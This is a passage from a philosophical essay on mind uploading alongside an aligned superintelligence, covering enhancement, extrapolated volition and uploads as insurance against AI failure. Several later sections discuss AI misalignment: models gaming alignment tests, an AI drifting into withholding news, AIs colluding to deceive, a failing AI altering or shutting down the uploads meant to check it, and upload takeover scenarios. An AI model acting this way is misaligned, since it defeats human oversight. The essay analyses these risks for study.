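- sociocultural entanglement, meaning purposes that come from ties to other people and traditions

The Independent gives the example of making a gift by hand to express a feeling for someone.

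Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion effective but incomplete. Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so he can't show that one makes up for the other. He also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. His case shows that deep redundancy need not make life bad, but not that nobody would lose anything important, since someone who agrees with Metz would still miss being useful.

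Such a person should not expect uploading to help. Bostrom's utopia includes people with greatly enhanced minds, and they are as redundant as everyone else. If AI can edit knowledge into a brain, making people superintelligent is one more thing it can do for them. To satisfy Yudkowsky's wish to grow by one's own strength, the AI would have to refrain from this too.

Enhancement might even spoil some of the activities people would do instead of work. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which scientists fully understand how genes and training affect weightlifting. A computer could predict each person's best lift, so the main uncertainty left would be who had missed a training session. If the athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. People could agree on limits, much as chess tournaments ban computers, but interesting contests are easier to hold among people whose abilities are roughly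 similar and not fully understood.

Wiblin defended being looked after by comparing it to his childhood, which he had enjoyed. He didn't understand what his parents were doing, but they kept him safe and let him play. Buterin pointed to people with more than $10 million who keep working, and said that many would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. Each is probably right about some people. But most children look forward to growing up, and a childhood that never ended might be much harder to enjoy.

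### Becoming someone else

A person who wants to grow into a superintelligence may no longer exist by the end of the process. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from *Deep Utopia* in which the world's richest man leaves his fortune for the benefit of a cheap space heater. The trustees can't tell what would benefit a heater, so they connect it to an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. It is hard to see how this benefited the original heater.

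Unlike a heater, people have wishes and memories that an upgrade could carry forward. But Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement does not cover enhancement, because it assumes that each new part works exactly like the old one, while an upgrade is supposed to change how the person thinks.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99% of whatever makes someone who they are, and the losses compound. About 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain after 100 upgrades, and less than 1% after 500. Nobody can measure character this precisely, and ordinary life also changes people a great deal. A woman of 40 has little in common with herself at four, but few people think the child died.

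A cautious person might save a copy of their earlier self and ask it, after each stage, whether it approves of what they have become. This would work for a while, but if the enhanced mind has acquired ideas that the earlier one can't follow, the two are like Conitzer's humans and ants. The earlier self would have to trust the later one's account of why it had changed, and the later self might approve of the result because its values had drifted.

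Enhancing people gradually would help, because each new ability would have time to become part of their lives. Yudkowsky wants something like this, though he doesn't say how fast it should go. The amount of enhancement matters at least as much. A person could probably improve their memory and remain themselves, but becoming the equal of a superintelligence would be a far greater change than any human has undergone.

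### When other people enhance themselves

Even people who want to stay as they are may find it hard to refuse enhancement once others have accepted it. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* asked what would stop one person from growing much faster than everyone else. Among six billion people, somebody's preferred rate of growth will be "really really fast", and that person could then make everyone else's efforts as superfluous as a Mind would.

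Suppose a town of 100 people makes its decisions by debate, and ten residents enhance themselves and begin to win every argument. The other 90 must enhance themselves too or lose their influence. If they all do it, nobody has an advantage, but all 100 have risked becoming someone they wouldn't recognize.

Buterin shares the fear, drawn from Hanson's picture of an economy of uploads, that without common rules, competition would favour minds that spend nothing on leisure and perhaps eventually do without consciousness. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

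An aligned superintelligence could make it much easier to refuse enhancement. It could guarantee everyone safety, an income and a vote, regardless of intelligence. In the town's debates, it could give each unenhanced person an advocate as clever as their opponents. Unenhanced people would still have lower status in some circles, but they wouldn't have to alter their minds to live decently.

The superintelligence could also limit how fast people enhance themselves. The same reader thought it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for it. It seems less odd if the enhanced person could take control of everyone else, since societies restrict weapons for that reason. But to enforce the limit, the superintelligence would have to stay more powerful than anyone it policed, so people who had enhanced themselves to escape dependence on a superintelligence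 would still live under one.

### How far a living brain can go

Much of what people want from a better mind may be available without uploading. Brain-computer interfaces could give someone quick access to facts, records and calculations. In a 2023 essay, Buterin expected them to cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. But the brain would still have to do the thinking. If someone spends ten minutes thinking about a question and ten seconds typing it, removing the typing saves less than 2% of the time.

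A person could receive answers through an implant without understanding them, just as a computer can certify a proof without explaining it. The implant may also need AI to infer what its user means. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI expects future interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. A person who got an implant in order to rely less on AI would then rely on AI to interpret their thoughts.

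Biological enhancement could improve understanding more, because it changes the brain itself. A superintelligence might improve memory and concentration, or add new neurons. The skull need not limit brain size if the brain can live outside the body and control it remotely. A brain with ten times the volume would be only a little over twice as wide, so signals would take about twice as long to cross it.

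Speed has a much firmer limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and most neurons can't fire more than a few hundred times a second. They can't be made a thousand times faster and still work as neurons. Buterin's million-fold difference would give a superintelligence more than 11 days of thought for every second of a biological human's. To follow such a mind as it worked, a person would have to leave the biological core behind, as Chalmers expects.

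Most understanding doesn't require this, because an aligned superintelligence can wait. If a person took a week to consider a proposal, the superintelligence would wait 19,000 years of its own thinking time, but it could do other things meanwhile. Someone with a rejuvenated body could spend several centuries on one difficult subject. But more time will not help if an idea has too many connected parts for even an enlarged living brain to hold in mind at once.

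Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will probably need to fuse with machines to keep their "collective grasp on the world". That is doubtful if the aim is for everyone to understand what is happening, because the benefit of uploading goes mainly to the person who uploads. An enhanced upload might grasp an idea that no biological human could, but it would have as much trouble explaining the idea to biological humans as the superintelligence did.

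People who want control over their lives, or work that matters, need an AI that will reliably hold back, and uploading adds little to either. People who want to understand for themselves what no living brain could hold do need uploading, but they would have to accept that they might no longer be the same person by the time they understood it.

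## Philosophical argument: emulated human deliberation as a source of values

The last of Conitzer's humans tried to give the ants what they would want if they understood more, and needed a council to debate what that was. An aligned superintelligence would have the same difficulty with people, because hardly anyone has thought through questions such as how to divide up galaxies or whether to alter human nature. One proposal is to let emulated humans think about these questions for a very long time and have the AI act on their conclusions. If that worked, uploading would have a purpose even for people who stay biological, because a few uploads could find out what everyone ought to want.

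### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguished a person's decision from their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B, then his decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should start from the volition of humanity as a whole.

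The AI would start with knowledge of the people whose volition it serves, which could be a complete readout of each brain or only an approximate model of each mind. It would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred plans to kill Steve, for example, the AI might find that Fred is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. It would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky included the condition about growing up together because he did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell".

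He named three things that make a volition hard to act on. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone's future wish could easily go either way. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and demand one if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

When the AI combines people's volitions, it weighs how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them, so a volition held firmly by 10% of humanity might outweigh one held half-heartedly by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. Yudkowsky changed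 his mind before publishing and decided that these rules suited a finished society better than an AI's starting procedure, but he left both views in the text.

The AI would first output what humanity wants in its place, which might be a better procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop safely instead of guessing. In a mailing-list message that June, Yudkowsky described it as a process that defines itself as an approximation to the collective volition. It predicts what people would conclude, so nobody has to live through the extra years or upload.

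Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral growth, since people once thought slavery was normal, and to keep programmers from having more say than anyone else. On the second point, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says a programmer is being a jerk if they reason that every choice is selfish anyway, so they might as well become God-Emperor of Earth.

### One person with an unlimited computer

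Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave emulation a much larger part. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out its goals instead of a list of them. Christiano's procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect brain-imaging data from a volunteer. A mathematical formula defines the emulation as the model that best explains the data.
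2. The formula puts this emulated person in a hypothetical setting with a computer of unlimited power.
3. The person uses the computer to make pleasant surroundings and to find company, by running copies of themselves, emulating other people or simulating whole worlds like Earth. They all think for as long as they need about what the AI should do.
4. They output a number, which they can make depend on how the real AI behaves.
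5. The real AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The AI only reasons about how steps 2 to 4 would turn out, as a mathematician can tell that a sum is even without adding it up. Nobody ever runs the steps, and no computer could. The AI could conclude that people who had thought carefully would give a low score to an AI that tortures humans, and so avoid torture before it knew much else about the answer.

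Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Readers on LessWrong soon found problems with this proposal. One compared the volunteer to a kidnap victim who, after ten years in a box with a moral question, might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the emulated person could make themselves very comfortable, but someone who can create any companion or pleasure may never get round to the question. Christiano also admitted that people who discovered they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. They might even direct the AI to benefit hypothetical people instead of the biological humans who built it.

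Another reader imagined encrypting the brain data with a code the AI can't break. The formula would still pick out the same person, but the AI couldn't learn from it what that person wants. So the AI needs a working understanding of people as well as a precise definition, and the obvious way to get that understanding is to study living humans and ask them questions.

### Alignment as a way of uploading someone

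Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, suggests that building an AI aligned with someone may just be a roundabout way of uploading them. A faster emulation of a person would be more capable than the original and plausibly still care about the original. Wyeth suspects this is essentially the only example of a smarter mind aligned with a weaker one. The paper divides the idea into four claims.

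| Claim | What it means | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident |
| Strong sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original | Roughly true of some people |
| Weak necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter AI aligned with a typical person except around an emulation of them | Has seen no convincing alternative |
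| Strong necessity | Only an emulation can be a perfectly aligned successor | A decent chance that it holds for nearly everyone |

The essay also outlines how to make an emulation without slicing a brain. A program would learn, from scratch, to predict one person's actions with the help of recordings from their brain. As training went on, the recordings would come from longer before each action, so that the program had to predict the person's choice instead of detecting one already made. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is keeping the outside world out of the task, so that the program learns the person and not their surroundings.

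The case for necessity depends on what values are. Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them. Such a wish is about a particular mind, so describing the wish fully may require describing that mind.

A commenter traced the disagreement to two views about ethics. On the first view, there are facts about the right way to turn someone's confused feelings and intuitions into consistent goals, and an AI could learn those facts and apply them to anyone. On the second, no such facts exist, and people can only think about what they want to value until they decide, in a way that depends on their own psychology. Wyeth accepts the second view and adds that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so finding them more or less requires running that mind. The commenter replied that philosophers are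 far from agreeing on this. If the first view is right, an emulated human might lack the ability or the interest to find the correct answer.

Even the second view supports uploading less than it seems to, because a living brain also runs the mind. It is also unclear whether a copy can decide for the original. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the theory that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He worries that the theory is indeterminate and makes people too passive, since they can't keep trying forever to match the self they would become and have to create it. If people partly choose their own values, a copy's choice is good evidence of what the original would choose, but the original still hasn't chosen.

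Wyeth also rejects the idea of shared human values and would align each AI with a single person. Another commenter suggested emulating all of humanity in one network. Wyeth answered that someone would still have to choose a voting system and rules for debate, and that the result would depend on those choices. Yudkowsky's plan has the same problem, because the programmers must decide how to weigh the firm 10% against the half-hearted 60% before the AI can find out how humanity would want them weighed.

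### Whether an aligned AI would need to ask

These proposals were meant to help people build the first safe superintelligence. Once an aligned one exists, they may no longer be needed. An AI that can set up a fair deliberation, keep the participants sane and report the result honestly must already understand people very well, so it could use that understanding directly.

One reply is that an AI can follow instructions without knowing what is good. If people tell an obedient AI to divide the galaxies fairly, it needs to know what fairness requires, and those people may not know either. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a generally intelligent machine can be good only if it makes its own moral judgments. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

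These are good reasons to think that obedience leaves moral questions open, but they do little to show that emulated humans should answer them. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence seems more likely to discover them than a group of uploaded philosophers. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing what we ought to do would not settle what to do. That leaves a decision for people, but living people can make it without the help of uploads.

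Uploads have a better claim to a purpose as a way to check the AI's predictions. An AI can test its prediction of what Maria will think about inheritance tax after a weekend of reading by waiting until Monday, but it can't quickly test a prediction of what she would think after a thousand years. Researchers could run an emulation of Maria 100 times from the same starting point, varying which arguments she hears first and whom she talks to. They couldn't do this with a living person, who can hear an argument for the first time only once. If 95 of the runs reach the same view, her volition has little spread. If the runs divide evenly, longer thought does not settle what she wants, and an AI that claimed to know would be wrong.

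Experiments on living people could answer much the same question about humanity in general. A hundred assemblies of 500 randomly chosen people could start with different arguments, and the differences between individuals would mostly average out. Repeated runs of an upload are uniquely useful only for learning about a particular person, and most people could probably accept some uncertainty about what they would think in a thousand years.

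People might also accept only conclusions that humans had reached, much as a defendant might want a jury even if a computer made fewer mistakes. That demand is reasonable, but it favours biological humans over uploads. Many philosophers think uploading is death, and anyone who agrees may not regard a committee of uploads as human.

### Choosing the thinkers and trusting the result

djbinder doubts that anyone needs an upload as a record of human values. Language models have learned a great deal about values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without killing them. Most writing, it is true, records what people believed without centuries of reflection. But an AI can ask living people to reflect for longer and learn from what they say.

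A few uploads would also be unrepresentative. A random group of ten has about a 90% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 1% of people, while a random group of 500 has less than a 1% chance. But volunteers for destructive scanning would be far from random. Believers in a soul or an afterlife are among the least likely to approve of uploading. Wyeth would pick the first uploads partly for their philosophical ability, and a commenter objected that such people are disproportionately atheists. Religious people would then have good reason to reject whatever the group decided.

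Thinking for a long time doesn't reliably improve people, either. One of Wyeth's readers had ancestors who already had religious freedom where they lived, but left to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. An emulation of one of them might spend a thousand years finding better arguments for persecution. Yudkowsky would reply that people wish to be better than they are, and that contact with others helps them become so, but he admitted he wasn't sure extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature.

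Living apart at high speed could also distort the thinkers. Another reader expected a fast copy to diverge quickly from its original, partly because it would find conversations with ordinary people boring. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change over time. The reader was not persuaded, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. A four-year-old, for example, would probably want her adult self to spend much more on sweets than the adult would choose to.

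djbinder considers a long reflection the hardest thing to emulate, to speed up and to validate. At five times human speed, the limit djbinder gives for current chips, a thousand years of thought would take two centuries. Better hardware could shorten that, but the upload's learning would also have to stay accurate throughout. Imagine that a small error in how its synapses change reverses one important moral belief per century. A one-year test would miss the error about 99 times in 100, yet a thousand-year deliberation would contain about ten such reversals. Even if the testers noticed a change in year 300, they would find it hard to tell a fault from an honest change of mind, especially if scanning had destroyed the original brain.

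### The people inside the deliberation

If uploads are conscious, a hundred copies of Maria, each thinking for a thousand years, would together live through 100,000 years to answer somebody else's question. Switching them off afterwards would look very much like killing them.

Maria could consent before the scan, and every copy would remember consenting, but a copy might want to stop in year 300. It should be free to leave and go on living, like a volunteer in any other experiment. This would make the results harder to interpret, because if the copies that lost faith in the project kept leaving, those that remained would agree with each other more than the full group would have.

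The thinkers would also face moral choices about whom to create. Christiano's volunteer could find company by simulating a world like Earth, but a faithful simulation would include Earth's wars and diseases. A LessWrong reader thought no moral person would run it.

One of Wyeth's commenters feared that people would keep emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. The commenter argued that a democratic government has a reason to respect its citizens' rights because they could overthrow it. Emulations would have no such power, so governments would not reliably defend their rights. An aligned superintelligence could inspect the servers and protect the emulations, so this danger is easier to manage after the transition than before it.

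An AI can avoid these problems by making a rough prediction of where the deliberation would end instead of running it. It doesn't need to imagine anyone in detail to conclude that most people would still oppose torture after a thousand years of thought. But for finely balanced questions, which most need long deliberation, it might have to follow somebody's reasoning step by step, and a prediction that detailed might itself be a conscious person.

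### Whether a close assistant becomes an upload

*DE-FACTO UPLOADING*, a short LessWrong post by GeneSmith, argues that aligned AI will produce uploads without anyone setting out to make them. Biological humans answer too slowly for an AI serving them at high speed to keep asking what they want, so it has to model their preferences. Those preferences depend on the situation and on the person's memories, so the model must include more and more of both. GeneSmith thinks that, in the limit, the model is an upload.

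People are already taking early steps toward this. *Guardian Angels* (2026), by the essayist Gwern, proposes personal language models that emulate a user's values "in the spirit of uploading", to amplify the user rather than replace them. *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses people who write partly so that an AI can recreate them later. One of Wyeth's commenters reports surprisingly good results from "sideloading", their group's term for giving a language model a very long prompt about a person. Wyeth doubts that a model built this way would behave like the person in unfamiliar situations.

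A model built from a person's behaviour draws on much less data than one built from a brain scan. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words, or 2.3 × 10¹⁰ bits of plain text. Describing the wiring of their brain takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 700,000 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since video would add a lot of data and a superintelligence could fill in whatever people have in common. But no amount of observation will reveal a childhood memory that never affected anything the person said or did.

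An assistant also doesn't need most of that detail. Wyeth points out that an AI can serve someone without knowing how they bend their wrist while flossing, and the same is true of many of their memories and private thoughts. A good butler predicts his employer's wishes very well without emulating his employer's mind. Slow answers also matter less than GeneSmith supposes, because an aligned superintelligence can make small decisions itself and wait a week for an answer about a large one.

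Modelling someone is also different from being them. A commenter told Wyeth that any powerful AI would model the people it deals with, whether or not it was aligned. Wyeth replied that having such a model is different from building the AI's decisions around it. For example, a chess engine that modelled Carlsen in order to beat him would not count as an upload of him.

GeneSmith may still be right about some assistants, especially if their users want them to act alone for years. But those users would then get the benefit of an upload's judgment without uploading, which leaves less reason to scan anyone for that purpose. An assistant might then also create a conscious copy of its user without asking, so people could reasonably tell their AI to keep its model of them rough and to ask more questions.

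### A long reflection by living people

Biological humans could do the deliberating themselves. Futurists use the term "long reflection" for a period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. An aligned superintelligence could keep the peace in the meantime, explain the options, and find the best arguments for each side.

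At the death rate Bostrom uses for rejuvenated people, about half of those who began a thousand-year reflection would live to finish it. New people would replace the others and have to learn what the debate had covered, but they would also bring fresh opinions. The participants would keep their families, work and neighbours, so they would be much less likely to end up in Yudkowsky's padded cell. They could also try an idea in one town before recommending it for a galaxy, and they would have to live with the results.

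A long reflection among living people could still go badly in two ways that uploading the participants would not fix. Rich or charismatic people might dominate it, and an AI that explains the options can influence the answer by how it explains them.

Uploads could mainly add speed, which matters only if there is a deadline. Forethought proposes delaying the first interstellar probes so that people have time to think, and an aligned superintelligence could enforce the delay. Many other questions need no single answer, because communities that disagree about how to live can live differently. That leaves fairly few decisions that everyone has to share, such as the rules every probe must carry, and people could take centuries to make them.

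Some people might want to upload so they could take part more fully. If a question about the future involved ideas too large for any living brain to grasp, an enhanced upload could consider it directly, while everyone else relied on the AI's simplified account. But the others would have no obvious reason to give the upload more than one vote.

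## Philosophical argument: uploaded people as insurance against AI failing or drifting

People who rely on an AI to explain the world to them have little protection if the AI goes wrong. The judgement that a superintelligence is aligned could be mistaken from the start, or could stop being true a century later. According to the insurance argument, some humans should therefore be capable enough to notice a failure and recover from it, and only uploads could be that capable. Uploads would then stand by in case the superintelligence failed, rather than build the first one as in the older safety plan.

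### How sure anyone can be about alignment

The available evidence concerns AI much weaker than a superintelligence. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher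 risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

Limited capability can't make a superintelligence safe, and it may not make ordinary AI safe for much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to do well on the tests without making them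 safer.

Researchers may have much better tests by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. But they would probably need AI to help develop and run those tests, so some doubt would be reasonable even about a system that passed them all.

### Breakdown, drift and values fixed too early

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's hospitals and power grid, and an update makes it stop working. Uploads might respond quickly. Carl Shulman estimated that trustworthy uploads could do a development team's work a hundred times faster on hardware a hundred times better, though they might have to wait for other programs to run (*Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, 2012). At that speed, they could do more than three months of thinking in each day of the emergency. A biological team would be much slower, but it could reinstall last month's version of the AI,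 and that would probably solve the problem sooner than either team could by thinking.

Uploads would be more useful if the AI had turned hostile and its earlier versions had the same hidden fault. People would then need fast minds that were not copies of the AI, but uploads would also find this failure the hardest to survive.

Slow value drift is hard to notice because people may change along with the AI. A superintelligence might start out completely honest, then over three centuries get into the habit of withholding news that would upset people. Nobody could point to a year when it became dishonest. If people had stored an upload of someone from the first year, they could wake her and ask whether this was what her generation had agreed to. A rejuvenated person who had lived through all three centuries might no longer find the habit strange.

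Old records would also reveal the change, and a stored copy of the original AI could examine the new one in far more detail than an upload could. But if the original AI already had a tendency to drift, the stored copy might approve of the result. An uploaded person from the first year might object when the stored AI would not. She might also object to a lot of real moral progress, so her objection should prompt an investigation rather than be taken as proof that the AI has drifted.

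An AI can also do exactly what its makers intended and still serve bad values. If a slaveholding country in 1800 had built an AI that permanently enforced its laws, the AI would have protected slavery without ever malfunctioning. Enhanced uploads might recognize such a mistake sooner than biological humans, but they would have to overpower the AI to correct it unless its makers had provided a way to change its values. A procedure for amending the AI's values would help much more than uploads would, and biological humans could use it too. Stored uploads from the founding generation could make matters worse, since they would probably defend the values that needed correcting.

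Shulman argues in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) that enhanced living people would help mainly by making better early decisions, such as how to align the first powerful AI. Early help would also matter most for keeping values from being fixed too soon, since that mistake is easier to prevent than to undo.

### When the insurance would pay

To be useful after an AI fails, uploads need abilities comparable to the AI's. Shulman expects enhanced biological humans to keep up with AI for no more than a few weeks or months, because the AI keeps improving while their brains stay much the same. Faithful uploads would fall behind too, so the uploads would have to be enhanced. They might not need to equal the AI at everything. Less capable uploads might still detect a failure, as an auditor can discover that a bank's accounts don't add up without being able to run the bank. Taking control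 away from the AI would be much harder, especially if it also controlled the security forces.

Uploads also have to be independent of the AI, which is difficult because they will very likely arrive after it. The superintelligence would probably design the scanner, work out how the neurons behave and make the chips. It could change an upload's beliefs during any of these steps, and the upload might never notice. A commenter on Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* suggests that whoever runs a society of uploads could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. A failing AI could do this to the uploads who were supposed to detect its failure.

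Uploaded people would be more independent of AI if they ran on separate computers with their own power supply. Two unrelated AIs could also build emulations from the same scan, and engineers could compare how the two behaved. Biological humans already have much of this independence, because no AI built their brains or can switch them off remotely.

Finally, the uploads need different weaknesses from the AI. An evolved brain and a trained AI should make somewhat different mistakes, but if the AI designs the uploads' enhancements, it may pass on its own blind spots. Copies of a single person also share that person's weaknesses. If an AI finds an argument that persuades one copy of Maria to stand down, the same argument will probably work on the other 999. An AI with access to a copy could test arguments on it until one worked.

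### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the superintelligence fails, a 20% chance that the uploads survive the failure with their minds intact, and a 30% chance that the survivors can put things right. The chance that uploads rescue everyone is then

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

Suppose the AI fails in 50 out of 1,000 possible futures, and uploads survive in ten of those and fix the failure in three. Uploads are then worth having as insurance only if they add less than a 0.3% chance of a disaster about as bad as the one they might fix.

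Most of that danger comes from the 950 futures in which the AI would have worked, since uploads can't ruin a future that is already lost. To break even, uploads could cause a disaster in at most three of those, or about one in 317. If a disaster caused by uploads were only half as bad, perhaps because human rulers would at least keep other humans alive, the limit would be six.

The result depends heavily on how independent the uploads are of the AI. If the uploads ran on computers the AI controlled, their chance of surviving its failure might be 1% instead of 20%, and the benefit would fall to 0.015%. If their chance of survival stayed at 20%, raising the chance of AI failure from 5% to 20% would increase the benefit to 1.2%. The less people trust the AI, therefore, the more they stand to gain from this insurance, but the more reason they also have to distrust uploads the AI helped make.

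### The danger that uploads add

Dearnaley argues that an upload with human values could still be misaligned, and that assuming otherwise is a serious mistake. A person can want what humans want without caring whether other humans get it, as Stalin did. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police, and these work because no criminal is vastly more capable than everyone else. Dearnaley thinks an upload with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against someone with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000.

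A virtual palace and virtual servants would take almost nothing from other people, but Dearnaley doubts they would satisfy a dictator, because dictators also want security, admiration and power over how others live. Dictators rarely retire, since they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Torture and thought control would also work better on people who exist as software, so most uploads would have as much to fear from a bad winner as biological humans would.

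Copying creates its own danger. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related uploads that will sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could save a worker's state when she was most alert, copy her for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Members would accept deletion, whereas a worker who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape. The group could also give thousands of copies different training, keep the most productive, and delete the others. Shulman expected such groups to outcompete ordinary uploads in an unregulated market.

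That economic pressure should be much weaker once employers can hire AI instead, but the military danger would remain. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. That prospect would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletions and replace its members afterwards, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

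Running uploads fast would turn a small lead into a very large one. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Shulman, considers a project four years ahead of its rivals. If its uploads run a thousand times faster than biological brains, they get 4,000 years of thought before anyone catches up. Salamon presents this as an opportunity to design careful safety measures, but people with worse motives could spend the same 4,000 years planning a takeover. Salamon herself warns that a clan of copies might gain control by economic means or by hacking.

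Even a kind upload could do terrible harm given enough time. It might destroy the world with a physics experiment it believed was safe. It might also grow bored with biological humans, whose speech would seem very slow to it, and decide that everyone would be better off merged into one mind. Suppose an upload has a one-in-a-million chance of making a catastrophic mistake in each year it experiences. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a million years in 1,000 calendar years, and would have a 63% chance of making such a mistake in that time. To keep that chance below 0.3%, the risk per experienced year would have to be about three in a billion.

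Optimists reply that a much more intelligent mind would be much better at assessing risks and reflecting on morality, so its yearly chance of disaster could be tiny. That seems plausible for disasters caused by physics experiments. Intelligence gives less protection against value drift, because someone whose values have changed will use their intelligence to pursue the new ones. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* can easily imagine drifting over centuries into someone who would horrify them now.

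Resetting uploads could prevent this. In Shulman's scheme, each copy works for a short period before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it, so its values don't have time to change. But resetting also erases whatever the copy has learned, so a guard reset every week will struggle to understand an AI that keeps developing. Salamon adds that a tyrant could use the same method to keep people's goals the way the tyrant wants them.

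### Making the uploads safer

Uploading many different people could reduce the danger, because no single person's character would decide the outcome. They could watch one another and would not all share the same weaknesses. This works only if they stay roughly equal. Dearnaley expects uploads to compete with each other as well as with biological humans, and the winner of a race to self-improve might soon be beyond anyone's control.

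Slower enhancement would help keep them equal and give testers time to check whether each change had damaged someone's judgement before allowing the next. Shulman warned in a 2012 paper that the first productive uploads might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom their makers had altered to work better, and that a company or state might use them anyway for fear of losing to a rival. An aligned superintelligence would remove much of that pressure. The drawback of slow enhancement is that the AI would keep improving while the uploads waited.

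Shared rules could limit copying and speed directly. Dearnaley would give each original person one vote, shared among all their copies, so nobody could win an election by making a million copies of themselves. Dearnaley also suggests forbidding some of the more dangerous abilities, or allowing them only to uploads who give up mental privacy or accept close supervision. Dearnaley thinks a well-aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload would have to enforce these rules.

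But uploads that a superintelligence can easily police are unlikely to defeat it after it fails. If people make the uploads strong enough to defeat it, they lose their best protection against the uploads. This is the most serious problem with the insurance argument, and improving the uploads' character only partly solves it, since nobody could be certain that character would last.

Shulman's work describes a way uploads might police each other. Suppose two groups that distrust each other agree not to build a dangerous technology. They form a joint inspection team of copies from both sides and run it inside a program whose code anyone can read. Both sides can inspect everything the team observes, and each member can raise the alarm separately. Members' messages must be public and too short to hide a code. After an inspection, the team returns to a state saved beforehand, so it can't take military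 secrets home. No superintelligence needs to supervise this, but somebody still has to check that the program and the computers are what they seem to be.

People could also keep the uploads switched off. A stored upload can't seize power or drift, and people could require several independent keyholders to agree before anyone woke it. Waking it for one year in every 50 would give it only 20 years of experience in a millennium at ordinary speed, which is enough for regular checks on the AI but not for much value drift. In a sudden breakdown, the plan would depend on living keyholders noticing the problem and reaching the storage site in time.

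### Cheaper insurance

Several independent AIs could provide much of the same protection. They would already be comparably capable, and different organizations could build them with different methods on separate hardware. They would cost less than uploads, and nobody would have to undergo destructive scanning. However, they might share faults from learning from the same human writing, or collude to deceive people. Uploads would add the most protection if every AI had the same fault and a human mind did not.

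Spreading people across many worlds, uploaded or not, would protect against a different problem by making a local disaster survivable. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that in Hanson's future, most uploads live in a few giant cities, where a few large bombs could kill them all. Dispersal would do little against a failing or drifting AI if every settlement depended on the same one, as they might if each departing probe carried a copy of one superintelligent guard.

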